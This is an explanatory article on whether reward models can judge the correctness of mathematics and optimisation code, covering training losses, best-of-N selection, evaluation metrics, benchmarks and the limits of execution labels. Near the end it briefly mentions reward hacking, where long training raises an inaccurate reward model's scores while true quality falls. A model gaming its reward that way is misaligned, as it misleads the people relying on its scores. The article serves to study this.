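# Can reward models tell whether mathematics and code are correct?

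## What does a reward model score, and what must it catch?

A reward model takes a prompt x and a candidate answer y and returns a score, r(x, y), meant to reflect how good the answer is. Most reward models start out as large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Developers use the scores to train another model to give answers that score highly. Once a model is in use, they can also use the scores to pick one answer out of several, without changing any model.

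Researchers were already training reward models for language models in 2019. People compared a language model's outputs, and the reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. In mathematics and code, an answer can please a reader and still be wrong. It can also be tested with a fixed check, such as comparing the final number with a known answer or running the program against tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, explains why a learned score is still useful. A fixed check needs a known answer, which a new problem does not have, and it usually gives a result only at the end, without showing where the reasoning failed.

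Optimisation modelling is a good place to see whether learned scores track correctness. Somebody describes a decision in ordinary words. A language model turns the description into a formulation (the variables, the objective and the constraints, stated mathematically) and then into a program for a solver, which is software that finds the best values of the variables. Suppose a workshop makes tables and chairs. A table brings a profit of 30 and takes 4 hours of work; a chair brings 5 and takes 1 hour. The workshop has 60 hours and 40 storage places, one for each piece, and it must make at least two chairs for every table. With t tables and c chairs, the formulation is:

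- maximise 30t + 5c
- hours: 4t + c ≤ 60
- storage: t + c ≤ 40
- ratio: c ≥ 2t
- t and c cannot be negative

The best plan is t = 10 and c = 20, for a profit of 400. Candidate A is a program that states the problem correctly and returns this plan. Candidate B reverses the ratio to t ≥ 2c. It runs without errors and returns a profit of 450, from fifteen tables and no chairs. Choosing the result with the highest profit would select B, so a useful reward model has to score A higher on grounds other than profit.

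### Kinds of reward model

The simplest kind of reward model returns one number for the whole answer. Developers build it by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal state into a number. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, calls such models scalar, while Liu and colleagues call them discriminative. The meaning of the number depends on the training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes models trained on comparisons, which return a relative quality score, from outcome reward models, which are trained on single answers labeled right or wrong and return the probability that an answer is right. That label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the correct answer through bad reasoning is labeled right.

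A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. For the workshop, the steps might be the objective, the hours limit, the storage limit and the ratio. A good process reward model would give candidate B high scores on everything except the ratio, which would show where the mistake is. Ranking whole answers requires reducing the step scores to a single number, which can be the last score, the lowest, or the product of them all. Liu and colleagues point out that some step labels record whether the step itself is correct, while others record how likely a solution that continues from it is to end in the right answer. A difficulty particular to formulations is that a missing constraint is not a step, so there may be no line to give a low score.

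A generative reward model writes a judgement in words before it gives a score. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model instructed to act as a judge. Others are trained to reason through the answer, and the score is the probability they then assign to the word "Yes". Some judges compare two candidates and name the better one, so they don't produce a separate r(x, y) for each. Given candidate B, a generative reward model could write that the plan of fifteen tables and no chairs conflicts with the sentence about two chairs per table, and reject it.

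Generative reward models take time to write their assessments, and the sources disagree on whether this makes them more accurate. Lambert states that they tend to trail other reward models on reward-model benchmarks. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude from direct comparisons that generative models typically beat discriminative ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially when choosing among several answers. The two claims conflict less than they appear to, because Lambert is referring to reward-model benchmarks in general, which also cover chat and safety. The survey's comparison is more relevant to mathematics and code, though the advantage it reports is limited to some reasoning tasks.

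### Learning from pairs

Single-number reward models mostly learn from pairs: for one prompt, a better candidate y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. The standard method rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every item i a strength pᵢ above zero, and suppose that i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Now write each strength as e raised to a score rᵢ, and divide top and bottom by the strength of i. The probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)), or σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) for short, where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the observed preferences most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

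loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose candidate A is better than candidate B. If A scores 2 points higher, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If A scores 2 points lower, σ(−2) is about 0.12 and the loss is about 2.13. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. The gradient with respect to the gap, A's score minus B's, has size 1 − σ(gap). This is about 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the gradient is about seven times as large when the pair is in the wrong order by 2 points as when it is in the right order by 2 points.

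The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, so scores of 5 and 3 produce the same loss as scores of −95 and −97. The scores therefore rank candidates for one prompt rather than grade them on an absolute scale. If all five candidate programs are wrong, the best of them still ranks first.

This is a problem when a system needs a cut-off. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for optimisation programs with this loss, maps its score to a number between 0 and 1, and treats the result as a confidence. The system accepts a program if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise searches for a better one. That may work well in practice, but the loss does not determine the threshold, so someone has to find it by trying the scores on data.

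Training on single labelled answers would avoid the problem, because the loss is then −log r for a right answer and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one, and r is an estimate of a probability. Zhou and colleagues chose pairs instead. They argue that single labels give the model less to learn from and make it more likely to rely on surface patterns, whereas five correct and twenty incorrect programs for one problem make a hundred pairs. But those hundred pairs still contain only twenty-five programs, and this kind of repetition can cause overfitting. Lambert reports that the reward model for InstructGPT, an early chatbot project, overfit when many comparisons from the same prompt were shuffled freely into the data.

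The formula works the same way regardless of how the better candidate is chosen. Human raters made that choice for chatbots. For code and mathematics, the choice is usually based on an execution label, which marks a candidate "correct" or "incorrect" after somebody runs it and checks the result.

### Choosing among candidates

Best-of-N selection is the most direct use of a score. It samples N candidates for the same prompt, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. *PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this with N = 32, first for the formulation and then for the code.

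A reward model can raise accuracy by selecting among a language model's attempts at a problem. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of 32 attempts is correct is then 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. To reach that ceiling, the reward model must pick a correct attempt whenever there is one; picking at random would still succeed only 10% of the time. The real ceiling is probably lower because attempts are not fully independent, and a sentence in the problem that causes an error in one attempt is likely to do so in many of the others.

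Majority voting needs no reward model and keeps the most frequent final answer. When that answer is wrong, majority voting fails, but a reward model can in principle still select a lone correct candidate. However, a reward model can also select a wrong candidate if it gives just one an inflated score, and such a candidate is more likely to appear as N grows. Several methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues aim to reduce this risk, for instance by lowering the scores of candidates about which the reward model is uncertain.

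Adding an in-context example, a worked case that shows what is wanted, to the reward model's prompt can also influence the choice. Before the workshop problem, the prompt might present a bakery problem with a correct formulation and a faulty one, each labeled as such. This leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Fan and colleagues include task-specific examples in their reward models' prompts to convey what to look for. In best-of-N selection, such an example helps only if it raises the scores of good candidates relative to bad ones, since adding one point to every score would not change which candidate is selected.

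### Five candidates and four properties

Three more attempts at the workshop problem contain errors that A and B do not show. Candidate C leaves out the storage limit. The best plan fills only 30 of the 40 places, so the limit has no effect with these numbers, and C returns 400, as A does. Candidate D has A's formulation, but its code crashes before the solver starts. Candidate E writes the hours limit as 4t + c ≥ 200. The storage limit and the ratio together keep 4t + c at 80 or below, so no plan can satisfy all the constraints, and the solver reports that no solution exists.

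Fan and colleagues want their reward models to attend to "mathematical correctness and structural completeness" in formulations and "code correctness and execution feasibility" in programs. These phrases cover four properties. A formulation is complete if it includes every variable, objective term and constraint the problem requires, and correct if each part it includes matches the problem. Code runs if it finishes without an error, and it implements the formulation if it gives the solver the same variables, objective and constraints.

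| Candidate | Complete formulation | Correct formulation | Code runs | Code implements formulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 400 |
| B | yes | no, ratio reversed | yes | yes | 450 |
| C | no, storage missing | yes, as far as it goes | yes | yes | 400 |
| D | yes | yes | no | no, it crashes first | none |
| E | yes | no, hours limit wrong | yes | yes | no solution exists |

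*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for auditing optimisation models, uses a coarser division into two yes-or-no tests, both of which a solution must pass: does the formulation encode the problem, and does the code implement the formulation? The division matters because identical programs can fail for different reasons. Suppose the written formulation includes the storage limit but the programmer forgets it. The program is then the same as C's and returns the same 400, but the fault is in the code, so a reward model that scores only the formulation cannot detect it.

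A formulation can differ from A and still be correct. Writing the ratio as 2t − c ≤ 0 gives an equivalent constraint, and Li and colleagues do not count equivalent rewritings as errors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *ORGEval*, a method for comparing formulations. They allow new names and a new order, but treat a version with slack variables (extra variables that turn an inequality into an equation) as a different formulation, because it no longer has the direct physical meaning of the text. The looser standard seems right for choosing a program to run, since the workshop gets the same plan either way.

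"Feasible" has two meanings here. In optimisation, a formulation is feasible if some set of values satisfies all its constraints. Fan and colleagues use "execution feasibility" to mean whether a program can run. Candidate D's formulation is feasible but its program does not run, while candidate E's program runs but its formulation is infeasible. Candidate B passes both tests and is still wrong. A model can score high on feasibility and rarely be correct. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports second-hand that the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 91.1% "solver feasibility" on one set of compositional problems, but only 0.5% of its formulations were correct.

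Infeasibility does not prove a mistake either, because a correct formulation can be infeasible for certain data, as Wang and colleagues note. If the workshop also owed a customer 45 chairs and had to store them all in its 40 places, "no solution exists" would be the right answer.

Running the programs is enough to rule out D and raise suspicion about E. Zhou and colleagues call both "syntactic errors", which is a little misleading, since E's syntax is fine and its flaw is a misstated constraint, much like B's. In both D and E, though, the failure shows when the program runs. A semantic error, as in B and C, is a program that runs and returns a value but does not model the problem that was asked. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model write programs for IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial optimisation problems, semantic errors outnumbered syntactic ones. Three rounds of self-review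 by the model repaired 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones.

So a reward model would be useful for catching B and C. Anyone who knows that the answer is 400 can reject B without one. C also gives 400, and its flaw shows only when the data change. If storage is cut to 24 places, A's program gives 8 tables and 16 chairs for a profit of 320, while C's still gives 30 pieces of furniture and a profit of 400.

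*ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool for building optimisation models in production, and acknowledges that the tool does not check a result once the solver has declared it optimal. It proposes using another language model to compare the solution with the original description, but warns that this checker could flag a sound solution as wrong and trigger a retry that ends in a worse one. A reward model can likewise fail by marking down A, as well as by letting B or C through.

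## How is a reward model's accuracy measured against execution?

To test a reward model against execution, the tester samples several candidates for each problem, runs them, and gives each one an execution label. The reward model then scores each candidate without seeing the label, the known answer or the program's output, and the tester compares the scores with the labels. The candidates should come from the language model whose answers the reward model will later judge, since a different model makes different mistakes.

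Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured reward models' accuracy on a large scale in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on the scores of a reward model that has learned human preferences. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes five sets of questions with checkable answers, among them MATH for mathematics and MBPP-Plus for short Python programs. Four language models each answered up to 500 prompts per set, 32 times per prompt, and each set's own checker labelled the answers. The team then dropped prompts that a model got right every time or wrong every time, because choosing among those answers can't change the result. They also dropped most prompts with under 10% or over 90% correct answers.

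This filtering makes it easier to compare reward models, but it also overstates how much selection helps in practice. Suppose a language model fails 40 of 100 problems on every attempt and solves 30 on every attempt. A reward model can change the result only on the other 30, so even a perfect one cannot raise accuracy by more than 30 points.

### The measures, worked on five candidates

Suppose a reward model gives the five workshop candidates these scores: A 2.1, B 2.6, C 1.8, D 0.4 and E 1.0. The execution labels mark A and C correct, since both return 400, and the other three incorrect. (C still lacks the storage limit, but the calculations here take the labels as given.)

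**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher. If candidates A and C are correct and B, D and E are incorrect, there are six such pairs. When A and C both score above D and E but below B, the correct candidate scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the accuracy is 67%. Random guessing would average 50%.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half (*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, 2026). For a single problem without ties, AUROC equals pairwise accuracy, so it is also 4/6 here. The two can differ when a tester mixes candidates from several problems.

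**Top-1 accuracy** is the share of problems on which the highest-scoring candidate in a fixed set is correct. B scores highest here but is wrong, so the reward model gets 0 on this problem. A random pick would be correct 2 times in 5.

**Best-of-N accuracy** is the same measure for N candidates sampled from a language model, and testers usually report it for several values of N. **Pass@N**, the ceiling for any selection method, is the share of problems with at least one correct candidate among the N. Together with the random baseline, they give the share of the possible gain that the reward model recovers:

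share recovered = (best-of-N − random) / (pass@N − random)

A perfect selector gets 1, a random one gets 0, and a negative value means the reward model does worse than chance. With all five workshop candidates, the share is (0 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about −0.67.

The five candidates can also serve as a pool from which to draw smaller sets. Averaging over every possible set of each size gives this:

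| N | Random | Best-of-N | Pass@N | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | undefined |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 70% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 100% | −33% |
| 5 | 40% | 0% | 100% | −67% |

At N = 2 there are ten possible sets. One contains two correct candidates, six contain one correct and one incorrect candidate, and three contain no correct candidates. The reward model succeeds on the first and on four of the six mixed sets, for a total of 5 out of 10. Given how often the language model is right, pairwise accuracy therefore determines the result at N = 2, but not at N = 3 or above.

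### How a fair average can hide a bad maximum

Pairwise accuracy averages over all pairs, but selection uses only the top candidate. A second reward model might rank the candidates A, B, E, C, D. A beats all three incorrect candidates and C beats only D, so the pairwise accuracy is again 4/6. But unlike the first reward model, this one makes no errors at the top of the ranking, so it picks A and recovers the whole possible gain.

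The risk from inflated scores grows with N and can be large even when pairwise accuracy is high. Suppose a language model is right 10% of the time, with independent attempts, and a reward model ranks every correct candidate above 99% of the incorrect ones, for a pairwise accuracy of 99%. The other 1% of incorrect candidates score above everything else. Best-of-N then succeeds when the sample contains at least one correct candidate and none of the inflated ones. The probability of this is 0.991^N − 0.891^N, which is 33% at N = 4 and 72% at N = 32, but only 31% at N = 128, where pass@N is practically 100%.

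Real reward models show the same pattern. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) reports an experiment on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 128 candidate solutions per problem. Choosing the highest-scored solution did slightly worse than majority voting when N was small and far worse when N was large. Methods that combined votes with scores beat plain voting at both small and large N. In PPE's programming set, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models made worse selections as N rose towards 32. They therefore record both a reward model's best accuracy at any N and its accuracy at N = 32. A gap between the two is a sign that the model's selections got worse as N increased.

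AUROC has the same weakness as pairwise accuracy. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct candidates scoring above a threshold against the share of incorrect ones, as the threshold falls. Selection from a large sample depends mostly on the far left of the curve, where only the highest-scoring candidates are above the threshold, but AUROC weights the whole width equally. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows in theory that the loss from imperfect selection depends on both this curve and the language model's coverage, roughly its chance of producing a good answer at all. No single number for the reward model can therefore determine how well selection will work.

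### How the numbers can mislead

Pooling candidates from different problems can produce a high AUROC for a reward model that cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. Suppose a language model solves an easy problem in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard one in 1 of 10. The reward model gives every answer to the easy problem 3 points and every answer to the hard problem 1 point. All scores within each problem tie, so selecting an answer by score is no better than chance. The pooled set has 10 correct and 10 incorrect candidates, which form 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In 81 pairs, a correct answer to the easy problem scores higher than an incorrect answer to the hard one. The 18 pairs within a problem are ties, which count as half each, and in the remaining pair the incorrect answer scores higher. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

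*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives the general formula in a medical setting. If a scorer gives every member of a group the same score, each pair within a group contributes one half, so the scorer can only exceed one half overall through pairs that span two groups.

*UniScale* (2026) describes a system for choosing a language model and how much computing to spend on a question. It reports an AUROC of 0.81 over 105,840 samples as evidence that the score is good for selection. Those samples come from only 210 questions, with 504 answers each across many settings. Part of the 0.81 may come from differences between easy and hard questions, which don't help anyone choose among answers to the same question. It is safer to compute the AUROC within each question and then average. Frick and colleagues partly address this by rescaling each prompt's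 scores to run from 0 to 1 before pooling, which removes differences in level but still compares answers to different prompts.

Pairs from the same problem are not independent evidence either. Both errors in the workshop example come from B's high score, so they amount to one mistake. With 100 problems, six pairs per problem and a pairwise accuracy of 67%, treating the 600 pairs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. If all six pairs from a problem tend to succeed or fail together, the margin is closer to 9 points. Resampling whole problems instead of pairs accounts for this dependence and gives a margin between the two.

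A related mistake is to split the data into training and test sets by pair. In the earlier example of a hundred pairs built from twenty-five programs, each of the five correct programs appears in twenty pairs. If a developer holds out a random fifth of the pairs for testing, nearly every program in the test set will also appear in the training set. The reward model can then score well by memorizing which programs are correct. Splitting by problem prevents this, provided that copies of a problem with different wording or numbers go in the same set as the original.

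Finally, a best-of-N figure means little without its baselines. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to rank their own programs by whether they pass all the tests. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 68.7% when it generated four programs per problem and chose one itself. A single program was right 65.4% of the time, so choosing at random would have scored about the same. When a trained judge chose among programs from the original model, accuracy rose to 70.4%. Training therefore raised the gain over random choice from 3.3 points to 5.0, a large improvement in selection, although accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. The room left for improvement depends on pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of the four programs is correct.

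### Turning coding problems into ranking tests

In *Scoring Verifiers* (February 2025), Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues described how to turn any programming benchmark with tests into a benchmark for reward models. They applied the method to HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short Python problems, and to their extended versions, which have many more tests per problem. The resulting benchmarks are HE-R, MBPP-R, HE-R+ and MBPP-R+.

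For each problem, the team had GPT-4o write many solutions, sometimes asking for partly wrong ones to get a wider range. They ran every solution and recorded the fraction of tests it passed. When two solutions passed the same fraction, they kept only one, and they discarded solutions that failed completely because of syntax errors or similar problems. This step would have removed workshop candidate D. From the rest, they chose up to five solutions with pass rates spread as evenly as possible, ideally near 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The fully correct solution is the answer from the original dataset.

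The number of tests limits how finely a benchmark can rank solutions. MBPP-R has 974 problems but an average of only 3 tests for each, so it has fewer than five distinguishable solutions for many problems. HE-R+ has 164 problems with an average of 764 tests, and MBPP-R+ has 378 with an average of 108. Both have five solutions for every problem.

Ficek and colleagues report top-1 accuracy, bottom-1 accuracy (whether the worst solution gets the lowest score), two rank correlations, and the average error in predicting the fraction of tests passed. Random choice would get 20% on the first two. Their results for four reward models on the extended benchmarks were:

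| Reward model | HE-R+ top-1 | HE-R+ bottom-1 | MBPP-R+ top-1 | MBPP-R+ bottom-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 68.3% | 62.8% | 70.9% | 40.5% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4% | 53.5% | 74.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 60.4% | 53.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 76.2% | 59.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% |

All four were better at finding the best solution than the worst. Trouble identifying the worst hardly matters for best-of-N selection, which uses only the top-ranked solution. The team also had language models write ten tests per problem and ranked the solutions by how many tests they passed. Tests written by o3-mini, a reasoning model of January 2025, put the best solution first 88.2% of the time on HE-R+ and 79.9% on MBPP-R+, ahead of every reward model.

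It is debatable whether a program that passes only some tests should get partial credit. Jiao and colleagues label programs only as correct or incorrect, because a program that fails one edge case is still wrong, and because the fraction of tests passed depends on how many tests happen to cover a given mistake. Using two labels seems better when the purpose is to pick a program to run.

A larger concern is where the wrong candidates come from. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward picked the best of five solutions 75.1% of the time on MBPP-R+. In PPE's programming set, which also builds on the extended MBPP, Frick and colleagues measured a pairwise accuracy of 49% for the same reward model, about what guessing would give. The settings differ in several ways. For MBPP-R+, Ficek and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt and used only the model's rating for correctness. The candidates also differ.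 In MBPP-R+, the correct solution comes from the dataset and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones, some of them faulty on purpose. In PPE, as in best-of-N selection, all the candidates for a prompt are one language model's own attempts to solve it, so they resemble each other much more closely.

PPE's results on those programs were generally poor. The best reward model reached a pairwise accuracy of 74%, and several stayed close to 50%. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel got 31%. If it favours the longer answer, as its name suggests, then always choosing the shorter one would be right about 69% of the time, better than all but one of the reward models and language-model judges in the published comparison. The models date from 2024, but it is still a good idea to compare a reward model with a rule as simple as "pick the shorter program".

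### Does a better benchmark score mean better selection?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, found a strong link for selection. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics but not programming. In five of the areas, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct answer above all three. Choosing at random succeeds 25% of the time. This measure is stricter than pairwise accuracy. In the workshop example, neither A nor C scores above all of B, D and E, so the reward model would get 0 out of 2 instead of 4 out of 6.

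The team then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from one language model, on seven sets of tasks that included mathematics and code. The models' average results correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics questions predicted especially well how the models would perform at choosing answers in both mathematics and programming.

Two features of the study make 0.87 higher than a user should expect. First, the reward models varied widely in quality, and large differences are easier to predict than small ones. When models have similar benchmark scores, the one with the higher score often does worse in selection. For example, one model scored 65.6 on the benchmark and averaged 49.2 in selection, while another scored 60.0 and averaged 53.6. Second, the study used a fairly weak language model to write the answers. With stronger ones, more of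 the 16 answers were correct, which left less room for selection to help and made the results less informative. The benchmark can probably rule out a bad reward model, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two good ones.

Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which is about fitting answers to individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26 between three benchmarks and results in best-of-N selection. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, which would make them very noisy. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining a reward model on checked outputs from the language model in use improved its choice of image captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The paper advises anyone choosing a reward model to test it on samples from their own language model. Neither study concerns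 mathematics or code, but the advice fits the contrast between PPE and MBPP-R+.

### Does it mean better training?

The link between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness is much weaker when its scores are used to train a language model. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that how accurately a reward model tells good answers from bad may not reflect how useful it is for selection, search or training. The evidence for this is clearest in training.

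Frick and colleagues made the first attempt to test reward models by having people rate the chatbots trained with them. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The team used each reward model's scores to pick pairs of better and worse answers, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those pairs by direct preference optimisation. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Four of the nine trained copies were rated slightly below the original model. Of the measures the team tried, a reward model's accuracy in predicting human preferences best predicted the final rating of the copy trained with it. Among the test sets with checkable answers, accuracy on mathematics was the best predictor.

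PPE's headline correlation was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the true value could lie between about 0.2 and 0.95. The team had also compared many measures before settling on the best ones. The votes recorded which answer people liked, even if it was wrong. PPE was a useful start, but it provides little evidence about whether accuracy on execution labels produces models that write better code.

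Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a language model writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. Each run started from the same language model, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Nine of the reward models came from the same family as that language model, had trained on matching prompts and did at least decently on the benchmark. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, about 73, was also the best of the 17 at selecting among 16 answers. It came from a different family, and training with it raised the average only to 54.5.

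*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for some of this. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. If the gaps between the workshop scores shrank to a tenth of their size, every measure in this section would stay the same, but the variance of the scores would fall from 0.62 to 0.006. The paper puts reward models on a common scale first, so a change of units alone does not affect the variance. A reward model then has low variance if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly.

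Low reward variance provably slows training because it makes the gradient very small. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a language model more slowly than an inaccurate one, and the same reward model can suit one language model but not another. Neither problem arises in best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

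The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. They altered that model's scores so that the ranking stayed perfect but the variance was low. Training with the altered scores produced slower improvement than training with reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and a negative correlation with accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to including the artificial reward model in a very small sample, and the researchers say that it does not hold in general. They add that accuracy matters more in long training runs, where training can raise an inaccurate reward model's scores while true quality falls.

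In this experiment, a reward model trained on the language model's own answers correctly ranked 66% of pairs of such answers and 63% of pairs from an outside dataset. Another, trained only on the outside data, got 59% and 76%. A benchmark built from the outside data would favour the second by 13 percentage points, yet Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this type worked poorly for training language models. Lower accuracy on the language model's own answers may not be the only reason for this, because the second reward model also had half the variance of the first.

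In a follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy treats all ranking errors as equally harmful when they are not. A wrong score for an answer that the language model almost never writes has little effect on training. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help if the language model writes that answer often and would otherwise settle on it. For the same reason, giving partial credit can slow training when the language model is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Shang and colleagues propose versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predict the results of training better than plain accuracy, but the correlation can still be weak.

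The length of training can also change which reward model looks best. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language models trained with two versions of a judge that reasons before it answers, one specially trained for judging and one off the shelf. The language model trained with the specialized judge peaked at 803 points on the paper's reference rating but fell to 501 by step 460, when the one trained with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. Among judges that answered without reasoning, the specialized version kept its lead throughout.

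## How reliable are execution results as the answer key?

Every accuracy figure so far depends on the assumption that execution labels are correct, which is the usual view for code. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) call execution "the most faithful reward" wherever a compiler or tests are available, and they count determinism as an advantage of such checks. But a deterministic check can still make the same mistake every time, either by passing an incorrect program or by failing a correct one.

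### Wrong formulations with the right optimum

In optimisation, the label usually comes from comparing the program's optimum with a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues count a match when the two differ by less than one part in a million. By this rule, candidate C gets the label "correct" even though it omits the storage limit. The omission also shows if the profit on a chair rises from 5 to 10. With fractions allowed, A's optimum is then 6⅔ tables and 33⅓ chairs, for a profit of about 533. C's optimum is 60 chairs and no tables, for a profit of 600, although the workshop can store only 40 pieces.

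The same thing can happen with any constraint that the best plan would satisfy anyway. Removing the constraint leaves the optimum unchanged, so comparing optima can't show that it is missing. Mathematics has a similar problem when invalid reasoning leads to the right final number.

One alternative is to compare the formulation with a reference formulation. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this, including turning both formulations into graphs. Zhou and colleagues used graphs to check their own results on 100 linear problems that came with reference formulations. Each variable becomes a node that holds its bounds and its coefficient in the objective. Each constraint becomes a node that holds its limit, and the edges hold the coefficients that link variables to constraints. The graph edit distance measures how much one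 graph must change to become the other. C's graph lacks the storage node and its two edges, so its distance from A's graph is above zero even though both programs return 400.

The team counted a formulation as correct on this test only if the distance was exactly zero. Where the graph test and the optimum disagreed, they read both formulations and decided for themselves. They did this for SemOPT, their full system, and for SIRL, a language model that other researchers had trained for optimisation:

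| System | Graph distance of zero | Correct after human audit | Optimum matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | 36% | 36% | 38% |
| SemOPT | 44% | 47% | 49% |

Two of SemOPT's 49 matches were wrong. In one, the problem specified a total investment of 200,000 yuan, but the formulation allowed any amount up to that. The best plan spent the whole budget, so both versions had the same optimum. Three other formulations failed the graph test but passed the audit. One of these required a whole number of trucks, a constraint missing from the reference formulation.

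The false-credit rate of 2 in 49 would be higher for a system that was right less often. SemOPT produced 53 wrong formulations, and about 4% of them matched the reference answer by luck. Suppose a weaker language model gets only 10 of 100 formulations right, and its wrong ones match by luck equally often. It would then have 10 deserved matches and between 3 and 4 lucky ones, so about a quarter of its "correct" labels would be false. False credit makes up the largest share of matches on problems that the language model usually gets wrong, which are also the problems where reward models are most useful.

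Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar audit in *OptiMind*. Their experts read 30 randomly chosen formulations whose optimum matched the reference and found all 30 correct. With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, and the formulations came from a strong system on problems that the team had already cleaned. The two audits are compatible, and both suggest that optimum matching works fairly well when the system is good and the reference answers are right.

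Running each program on new data would catch more of the lucky matches. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) gives the language model one set of data and hides the others. Its strict measure counts a program as correct only if it solves every set, and accuracy on this measure was significantly lower. Only 23 of the 164 problems have more than one set of data, so the strict measure could lower accuracy by at most 14 points. The effect might well be larger if every problem had hidden data.

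The same benchmark checks the plan as well as its value. The plan must satisfy all the constraints of the reference formulation and reach its optimum. This check would not catch C on the original data, because C's plan of 10 tables and 20 chairs is the right one. With chairs at 10 each, it would catch C, because C's plan of 60 chairs would break the storage limit.

Another remedy is to choose problems whose constraints affect the answer. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* describes RetailOpt-190, a set of retail problems with hand-verified answers and constraints that bind jointly. Leaving out a binding constraint usually changes the optimum, so a program like C would get the label "incorrect". The best system in the survey's comparison solved 31.1% of these problems.

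### Right formulations that miss the reference answer

A correct program can also fail to match the recorded answer if the problem is ambiguous. Suppose chairs bring 10 each and the problem doesn't specify whether the workshop must make whole tables and chairs. If they must be whole, the best plan is 7 tables and 32 chairs, for a profit of 530. If fractions are allowed, the maximum profit is 533.33. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) notes that some benchmark problems have this ambiguity, and that even human experts find it hard to resolve. Whichever answer the benchmark records, a program based on the other reading is labeled "incorrect".

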